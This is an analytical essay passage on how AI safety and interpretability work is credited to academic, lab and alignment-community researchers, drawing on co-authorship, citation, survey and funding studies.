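Printed affiliation is the easiest rule to check, because two people who count the affiliations on the same first page will get the same shares. It also gives a paper with 25 authors no more weight than one with three. This makes it a sensible rule for comparing institutions over hundreds of papers.

On the five papers with known affiliations, universities get about 2.1 units of credit, frontier labs 2.0, alignment organisations 0.3, and everyone else 0.6. The alignment community gets little credit because most of the people on these papers who shared its concerns were working at a lab or a university. It is more a network than a set of employers, so counting employers will usually miss it.

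Fractional counting also ignores differences in contribution, giving all 25 people on the 2021 paper 4% each even though Elhage and colleagues mark some as core contributors. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda calls the paper a team effort and singles out Chris Olah, Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson, who together get 12%. Nanda had left Anthropic by the time he recorded the walkthrough, but his 4% is still credited to the company.

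How a paper lists affiliations also affects the results. On Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, Tom Brown gives a Gmail address and no employer, so a sixth of the credit goes to no institution. On the Outlier Exposure paper, Mantas Mazeika lists the University of Chicago but gives an email address at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, a separate institute. Both are academic, so the paper's label doesn't change, but a ranking of universities would be slightly wrong.

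### Entry routes and founders

Entry route is a better guide than affiliation to what people read, whom they expect to convince and which earlier work they are likely to miss. It also explains the complaints about rediscovery in interpretability much better. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the cultural sense of "mechanistic interpretability", which applies this rule, describes a paper's authors "rather than their methods or objectives".

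Slepnev's *Announcement* documents Turner's route, naming him as a winner of the AI Alignment Prize for work he submitted in the second half of 2018 on penalising an AI for having too large an impact on the world. He received $7,500 of the $20,000 awarded. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, funded the prize while he was working at OpenAI. Christiano came in by two routes, a Berkeley doctorate and years of activity on LessWrong, so the rule doesn't determine which one counts.

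The label for Dan Hendrycks's work depends on what counts as entering the field. He trained at universities, but by his own later account he chose AI because of advice about existential risk. The label would also change if "lead author" meant the last author instead of the first. The last author of Outlier Exposure is Thomas Dietterich, an established professor who thought the main danger was algorithms that don't always work.

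The rule becomes circular for a community's founders. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat Anthropic's 2021 paper as part of the start of mechanistic interpretability for language models. Elhage could hardly have entered the field through a community that the paper was helping to create. This use of the rule doesn't settle how he came to AI before that.

### Motives on the page

The reason a paper gives has the advantage of dating from the time of the work. It is also public, so nobody has to guess at private beliefs.

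Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open the CIRL paper with a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people who use a machine they can't easily interrupt had better be sure it has the purpose they really want. They follow it with the myth of King Midas and a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so it repeatedly dumps and re-cleans the same dirt. They plainly state an alignment motive, though Wiener raised the worry forty years before MIRI was founded. They also mention everyday uses such as self-driving cars and personal assistants.

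In the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues hope that reverse engineering will help researchers anticipate safety problems in powerful models that nobody has built yet. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, recommend anomaly detection for finding new astronomical phenomena, unknown diseases and failing sensors.

The result for the activation-addition paper is the most surprising. Its October 2024 version begins with capabilities. Turner and his co-authors suggest that models have abilities that prompts don't bring out, which they call an "elicitation overhang". In their example, a model learns to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may have the internal machinery for eloquent mathematics, but there may be no prompt that produces it, because nothing in its training data was both eloquent and mathematical. Adding activations might switch on both abilities at once. Someone who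 read only this introduction would probably think the paper was an attempt to get more out of language models, and would be surprised to learn that its lead author had won an alignment prize.

Authors give the reasons that suit their readers, as Hendrycks admitted doing. The rule also undercounts people who keep quiet. Leech reported that he had several times met academics who were interested in alignment but had left no public sign of it. Authors may have several motives for one paper, such as an interesting technical problem, a student's preferences and some thoughts about safety, which outsiders will find hard to separate.

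### Subjects and ancestors

Labelling by subject matter is the most useful rule for finding relevant work wherever it comes from. It puts the planted-hint paper in both groups. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with the basic demonstration for modern language models, and notes that the question of whether explanations are faithful is older than these models.

Activation addition looks thoroughly academic by this rule. Most of the experiments involve making a model write on a chosen topic, turn a negative film review positive or produce less toxic text, and the team compares its results with several earlier methods for controlling generated text. But the rule can include far too much. In a reply to an estimate that Leech published in 2020, someone who deploys AI models in hospital radiology clinics described building extra models to spot anomalies, such as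 a scan of the wrong body part. Outlier Exposure is also about spotting anomalies, but this person's work has little to do with either community.

Ancestry is the right rule for credit disputes, which are mostly about ideas. Tracing it often turns up earlier work that a title doesn't mention. Outlier Exposure trains a network to spread its probability evenly across classes when it sees unfamiliar inputs, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Lee and others for this part of the training objective. Lee's team used images generated by a second network as the unfamiliar inputs. The newer paper's contribution was to show that large, varied collections of real images and text worked well without being tailored to the anomalies in the test.

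The activation-addition paper names a 2020 precursor, which predates the optimised steering vectors of 2022. In that work, Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to push a language model's activations towards a chosen attribute while it generated text.

Almost everything has academic ancestors if one goes back far enough, so a sensible use of the rule stops at works that contain a substantial part of the method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues connect CIRL to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer tries to design incentives for an employee who has other aims, but nobody calls CIRL an economics paper. They cite a 1975 article on incentives called "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". They also explain that the comparison fails because an employee has their own desires, whereas a robot would follow the right reward function if anyone could write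 it down. A resemblance found afterwards also doesn't prove influence. Elhage and colleagues, for example, note that one of their observations parallels a 2014 result about word vectors, without saying that they got the idea there.

### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

The choice of rule matters even more when people add up the contributions of whole communities. Gavin Leech, the only university author on the activation-addition paper, tried this three years before that paper appeared. His 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, won a prize from CEA, a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement. Leech argued that academics in neighbouring fields contributed at least as much as effective altruists did, to within an order of magnitude. He was highly confident that the academic contribution was notable but had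 low confidence in any particular figure. He declared a conflict of interest because he was a doctoral student.

Leech's effective-altruist side included MIRI, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and independent researchers. He guessed that a third of this work took place at universities, and he counted that third only as effective altruism to avoid double-counting. He also left Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, the home of CIRL, out of his academic total.

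For academia, he started from 84,000 to 103,000 computer scientists working on AI. He then estimated the share of their work that was relevant to controlling very advanced AI:

$$SR = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL)$$

*C* is the share of AI research that goes into capabilities, and *S* is the share that goes into the safety of present systems. *CS* is the part of capabilities work that also helps with present safety, and *SL* is the part of present safety work that also helps with long-term safety. Leech then treated each unit of this academic work as 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem. He left out industry, non-technical research and every academic field except computer science to keep his estimate low.

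He had several counts of the smaller group. Ninety-four people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and to his knowledge about 37 of them were full-time researchers. A 2019 review of the year's safety research covered about 110 researchers, most of whom were effective altruists or close to the movement.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that *C* is 90%, *S* is 5%, *CS* is 2% and *SL* is 10%. The relevant share is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0068. For 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 612 researchers, or about 122 after the 80% discount. Academia would then be slightly ahead of the 110 on the other side. But *SL* multiplies both terms of the formula, so the total is proportional to it. If only 2% of present safety work helped in the long term, the 122 would shrink to about 24.

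Relabelling has a similarly large effect. If a third of the 110 researchers are at universities and a strict count of affiliations moves them to the academic side at full value, the totals become about 159 for academia and 73 for effective altruism. Academia's lead grows from 1.1:1 to about 2.2:1, although the research is unchanged.

As a check, Leech listed academic ideas that matter for alignment, including TAMER, a precursor of the 2017 preferences paper. He also listed inverse reinforcement learning, which he dated from 2004 to 2016. The CIRL paper is from 2016. If he meant to include it, he credited academia with work from a group that he left out of his total.

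### The reply that favoured the smaller group

In one early reply, the writer put about 70% of the value-weighted work on the effective-altruist side. They gave roughly 30% weight to Leech's comparison being about right, but thought the discount on academic work should be much larger than 80%. With the invented numbers above, the discount would have to rise to about 92% for academia's share to fall to 30%.

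Two later comments attribute this reply to "Buck", almost certainly Buck Shlegeris, who later helped found Redwood Research. Gertler (2020), in *EA Forum Prize*, lists him among the prize-winning writers on the same forum that September. His work on alignment gave him a stake in the answer, as Leech's doctorate gave Leech one.

He mainly argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, so people trying to do something else will rarely help much with its core problems. He also noticed a tension in Leech's evidence. Leech had found nine academic contributions over two decades, but thought that two pieces of effective-altruist work from a single recent year were more significant. Leech answered that the nine were only examples he had happened across. He agreed that weighting work by value was clearly better than counting heads, and asked whether anyone had reviewed alignment contributions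 that way. In a later comment, he seems to have concluded that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound.

The 70% is an informal judgement with no calculation behind it, and the weights in Leech's model are also guesses, so neither can show who contributed more. The underlying disagreement in the exchange is about how much research helps with a problem its authors weren't trying to solve.

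### Judging work by its content

Some people in the alignment community want it to judge research by its technical content rather than its motives, partly because funders who want to support much more research will need to pay people who don't share their worries.

Shlegeris's argument supports the opposite view, but little is known about the size of the effect. Another commenter on Leech's post asked how much less useful work becomes when its author doesn't know about existential risk from AI, and guessed that the loss might be only 10% but wouldn't have been very surprised by 98%. The commenter concluded that the community shouldn't ignore academics even if the loss is large, because persuading more of them to work on the problem for the right reasons could then bring a huge gain.

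The argument for labelling by content is convincing for a finished paper such as Outlier Exposure, since readers can check the results without knowing the motive. Motive matters more when a funder is choosing between researchers who haven't started their next projects, because it may help predict what they will do when the original question stops being productive. Even then, motive is weak evidence of where a technique came from.

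None of the five rules shows whether a technique would have appeared without a particular community. In a discussion under the forum post *the ai people have been right a lot*, one participant, who admitted to knowing little about the field, doubted that the safety movement had made much difference to interpretability, since companies had commercial reasons to study their own models. The question is still fair, but answering it would take evidence about what other researchers were about to do, and a paper's first page doesn't contain that.

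### A statement that keeps the facts apart

A writer can avoid most of these problems by replacing the label with four facts: the idea, the people, their institutions at the time, and the precursors. For activation addition, the statement could read:

Turner and six co-authors showed in 2023 that adding the difference between a model's activations on two prompts can steer its output without optimisation. Two of the seven authors were independent, and the others listed MIRI, the University of Bristol, Arb Research, MATS and Anthropic. Dathathri and colleagues had used a classifier to alter a language model's activations in 2020, and Subramani and colleagues had steered a language model with optimised vectors in 2022.

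This description is longer than "an alignment technique", but each part can be checked and corrected separately. If someone finds an earlier example that didn't need optimisation, only the claim about the idea and the list of precursors have to change.

The words "at the time" prevent a common mistake. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both the 2017 preferences paper and Anthropic's 2021 paper. Crediting learning from human preferences to "Anthropic's Dario Amodei" names the right person, but it gives the company partial credit for work he did at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed.

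## Is there a measurable divide between the communities?

Whether academic and alignment researchers form two separate groups depends on whom they work with and what they read across thousands of papers, so labels on single papers can't show it. Several teams have tried to measure this kind of separation, but the largest studies look at the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased hiring software. Their methods would also work for academic and alignment researchers, and some of their results are relevant to that question.

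### Co-authorship and homophily

In a co-authorship network, each author is a point, and a link joins two people who have written a paper together. Homophily is the share of links that join two members of the same group.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo study safety, and Dev, Eli and Fay study ethics. Everyone has co-written papers with both colleagues in their own group, which makes six links, and Cleo and Dev have also written a paper together. Six of the seven links connect people in the same group, so homophily is 6/7, or 86%.

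The homophily figure means little without a comparison. Six people form 15 possible pairs, six of them within a group, so random links would give a homophily of about 40%. In a large network, researchers usually keep the links fixed and shuffle the group labels many times to see how often chance produces a network as divided as the real one.

The map also shows the distance between researchers. Ana has never co-written a paper with Dev, but Cleo has done so with both, so Ana is two steps from Dev and three from Eli.

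### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML and ACL. They kept the 6,442 papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model then judged to be mainly about safety or ethics. A paper counts as pure safety if all its matching keywords come from the safety list, pure ethics if they all come from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. Authors get their labels from the keywords of all their papers. The author network contains only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection.

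Homophily in this network, the share of links that join two authors from the same group, was 83.1%. Of the links involving at least one safety author, 73.5% joined two safety authors, and the equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the groups lowers both groups' percentages but is counted only once in the total. These percentages imply that about 47% of all links join two safety authors, 36% join two ethics authors and 17% join one of each. If authors kept the same number of links but found their partners at random, about 51% of links would stay within a group, so the separation between safety and ethics is large.

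However, those three kinds of link add up to 1,000, which leaves no room for mixed authors, and 51% of the people in the network are mixed. The calculation probably left them out or assigned each of them to one side. If it left them out, the 83.1% covers less than half of the network and omits the people most likely to connect the two fields. The mixed label also includes many people who hardly work on both subjects, because one ethics keyword, such as "transparency" or "misinformation", in one abstract is enough to make a safety researcher mixed.

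Some of the homophily also comes from the labeling method. The labels come from the same papers that create the links, so two people who wrote all their papers together always get the same label. Shuffling the labels removes this effect from the comparison networks but not from the real one, which makes the real network look more divided than it is.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of authors they could connect within a given number of steps:

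| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Only 16.9% of cross-group pairs are connected within five steps, a real shortfall from the 21.5% expected with shuffled labels. But two ethics authors are even less likely to be connected than a cross-group pair. Much of the distance seems to come from sparse connections among ethics researchers, and not only from a gap between the fields. At seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average for pairs within a group is no longer statistically significant.

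The study's findings about boundary spanners are weaker than they first appear. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few brokers. But the figure is still 52.9% when the field labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people have very many co-authors.

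They also call the connections between the fields unusually fragile. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of paths that ran through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. With shuffled labels, it fell about as much, from 86.4% to 47.5%. A large share of the paths between safety and ethics does run through a small number of people, but the share would be nearly as large between any two groups drawn at random from this network.

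### Both sides of the credit disputes count as safety

Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "interpretability", "out-of-distribution" and "human feedback", so a university paper on probes and an alignment researcher's paper on sparse autoencoders would normally both count as safety papers. Yonatan Belinkov and Dan Hendrycks, who took opposite sides in the dispute over *Representation Engineering*, would probably count as members of the same community. A high homophily figure for safety therefore can't show whether their two circles write papers together.

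The choice of sources also leaves people out. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they aren't peer-reviewed and because many would appear twice, once as a preprint and once as a conference paper. That is sensible for a study of conferences, but it omits Alex Turner's original steering post and the papers Anthropic publishes only in its Transformer Circuits Thread. People who publish only in such places don't appear in the network at all, though they are the people an academic might most readily place in the alignment community.

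Studies of subject matter also tend to group the two communities together. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and read 383 papers in detail. Their list of influential contributions includes work on corrigibility (whether an AI will accept correction), a long-standing concern of the alignment community, as well as InstructGPT and the softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. The largest group of papers was about noisy data and unusual inputs, a standard engineering problem.

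The review concludes that safety research is a broad continuation of older engineering practice and that people shouldn't define it by existential risk. Its search terms favoured this result, since any paper with a word beginning "robust" could qualify if it gave safe AI as a reason for the work. The review also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which it acknowledges. It is good evidence that the two communities' subjects overlap, but it can't show whether their researchers know each other's work.

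*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports a newer count of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 34.9% of them on interpretability. Machine learning and language conferences published 97.1% of the papers. Safety is plainly an established subject at these conferences, but the 97.1% doesn't show how much safety work appears elsewhere. The researchers searched only three other venues, all focused on ethics, so they couldn't have found a paper that appeared only on a forum.

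### Who refers to whom

Co-authorship is a strict test of contact between the communities, because researchers can learn from the work of people they would never write with. Roytburg and Miller chose it over citations partly because citations are a noisy measure of influence, but *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes their result as a finding about citations. The difference matters for credit disputes, which are usually about whether someone read and cited earlier work.

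*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) comes closer to measuring what researchers read. It compares 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. No comparable conference is devoted solely to safety, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to add preprints from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers. Kasirzadeh is a boundary spanner, with posts at Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind.

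A language model scored how far each AI safety or ethics paper engages with the other field and combines the two fields' concerns. It put 95.4% of the papers in a category called disengagement. About 60% of the safety papers never refer to ethics research, and 75% of the ethics papers never refer to safety research. Among the few papers that do engage, ethics researchers are more likely to reject the other field's outlook, and safety researchers are more likely to mention ethical concerns alongside their own.

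Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores don't show whether a lack of engagement was deliberate. A paper on spotting blurred photographs gets the lowest score because ethics research isn't relevant to it. The scoring was also uncertain. When the two researchers scored a sample by hand, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores, so the later figures aren't fully independent.

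For the disputed techniques, the paper's sorting of topics is more useful than the 95.4% figure. It puts sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis, outlier detection, learning from human feedback and the monitoring of written reasoning on the safety side. By this division, the arguments over who invented these methods took place within one field.

### The alignment community's own publications

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) examined the alignment community's forum posts and papers. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum and applied work mostly in preprints, but the study found no sharp break between the two. The leading authors in one cluster of topics included professors and a forum writer. The study predates ChatGPT and the growth in safety research that followed, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

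According to *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, about half of the respondents to a survey by Thibodeau and colleagues from the same year called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the separation that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe in interpretability, though about half of the respondents didn't consider the forum their main outlet.

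Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's culture instead of its papers. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they call it an "epistemic community", by which they mean a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They trace how it sustains itself through four activities:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasting
- research
- prize competitions

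Turner won a prize for alignment work before publishing his steering method on a forum. Ahmed and colleagues also find that the community's members are spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Their study covers only this one community, so it doesn't show how the community compares with others, such as computational linguists, who also have their own meetings, prizes and career paths.

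*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) interprets their study as a warning about close networks and too much reliance on reputation. It proposes written rules for sharing evidence so that outsiders can check the community's claims.

Members of the community have made the same complaint. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 what mistakes the movement had made. Being too insular was among the most common answers, though the experts reached no consensus. Nobody from MIRI, which many would consider the most insular group, took part.

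Transformer quotes a 2023 post in which David Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers gave him for not publishing in academic venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others were that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers or were too busy. These reasons fit a division maintained by habit better than one caused by disagreement about methods.

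### What experts have heard of

Another way to look for a divide is to ask whether people know each other's vocabulary. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with postgraduate training or experience in machine learning. Most were academics, and about 10% of those he emailed replied.

Among the academics, 70% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The figure was 63% for scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, but only 30% for the alignment problem itself.

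In Field's detailed results, 21% of all the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and others were somewhat familiar with it. Field writes in his abstract, however, that only 21% had heard of it.

Specialists in any field are likely to know terms that people in neighbouring fields don't. Field also asked about machine learning terms, and 44% of the academics were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard kind of statistical model. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about machine learning. Missing vocabulary is therefore partly due to ordinary specialisation, though 70% is still high for an idea that many alignment arguments start from.

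The answers about risk divide people more clearly. Field asked them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-level or better AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
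| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Across the survey's nine statements, academics and industry staff differ by about 0.2 points on average, while academics and safety researchers differ by almost one point. Answers to these questions vary much more with whether someone works on safety than with whether they work for a university or a company.

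The averages for safety researchers are weak evidence. They are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from about seven people. Most of these researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded Field's study. People who have just chosen to spend a summer on AI risk can be expected to worry about it more than a random sample of safety researchers would. But most academics agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the groups disagree more about how likely the danger is than about whether the subject matters.

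### Money and careers

Alignment philanthropy connects the communities by funding university research, such as the work at Stuart Russell's center in Berkeley. Government money has connected them less. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field turn to donors. This can leave the field dependent on very few people. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, expanded the community in 2022 and then dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt.

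Funders can also help create the division they later observe. In 2023, a doctoral student in Amsterdam predicted in a forum post, *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, that academic safety research would grow faster than the work of independent alignment researchers and nonprofits. One commenter advised effective altruist funders to avoid projects that could probably get an academic grant and to look for ones that mainstream researchers found "uncool". This is a reasonable way to make limited money go further, but if funders follow the advice, projects with alignment money will look less academic than others partly because funders chose them on that basis.

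Another commenter on the post pointed out that governments and universities had long funded safety research in forms that effective altruists rarely noticed, such as a laboratory for safe autonomous systems at the University of York and DARPA's assured autonomy programme. This research grew out of the kind of hazard analysis that engineers do before an aircraft may fly. A division into two communities leaves out this academic safety work, because its history is separate from those of both the alignment community and the language researchers who complained about that community.

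The student's forecast was plausible. By late 2025, Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which had no shortage of students. Applications to MATS, the alignment community's own route into the field, had risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. A student interested in both routes could take one after the other.

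Higher pay in industry also draws people away from universities and nonprofits. The average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Universities and nonprofits can offer independence instead, but the pay gap is wide enough to affect where many graduates work.

### Labs and everyone else

The difference in pay raises the possibility that companies are now further from universities than the alignment community is. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, measured how often academics and company researchers write together, using about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. They compare the real share of papers with both kinds of author to the share that would result if teams formed at random. When every author is either an academic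 or from industry, a random team of *k* people includes both kinds with probability

$$P_{\text{mixed}}(k) = 1 - p_A^k - p_I^k$$

Here *p_A* and *p_I* are the shares of academic and industry authors in the whole collection. Suppose 80% of authors are academics and 20% work in industry. A random team of five would include both with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵, or 67%. If only 20% of five-person papers did, the collaboration index would be 20/67, or 0.30.

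In most months, the real index was between 0.23 and 0.37. Many papers had unclear affiliations, so the researchers checked samples by hand and estimated the rest, which raised the range to between 0.33 and 0.47. After this correction, the share of papers with both kinds of author stayed nearly the same, at about 27% in 2021 and 28% in 2025, although the number of papers more than tripled.

Maganur and Kejriwal conclude that a persistent institutional divide separates the sectors, and suggest that the cost of computing may explain it. But random teams are a very strict standard of comparison, because most people write with colleagues in their own department or office. Papers that combine authors from two particular universities would also be much rarer than chance predicts. The lack of change is stronger evidence than the low index, because it shows that the rush into language models didn't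 bring the sectors closer together. The study's industry category also covers every kind of company, so a frontier lab might collaborate far more or far less than the average.

There is also less systematic evidence about frontier labs in particular. Transformer reports that training a frontier model in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department could afford. Krueger says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. Labs may also restrict publication unevenly. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a "much, much lower bar" for publication than claims about its downsides.

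In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of safety and ethics experts, several participants doubted the neutrality or rigour of company research. One was troubled by the assumption that the labs must be right because they have the best scientists. Another suspected that the safety community undervalues work from traditional academia. Both attitudes may exist at once, and a university researcher could run into either.

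The labs do, however, have ties to the people around them. METR has hired former lab staff as well as people from the funders and career organisations linked to effective altruism. Transformer found that safety researchers in the San Francisco area commonly have friends or partners at the labs. It also reports that access to models varies within companies, and that some employees have little more access than academics.
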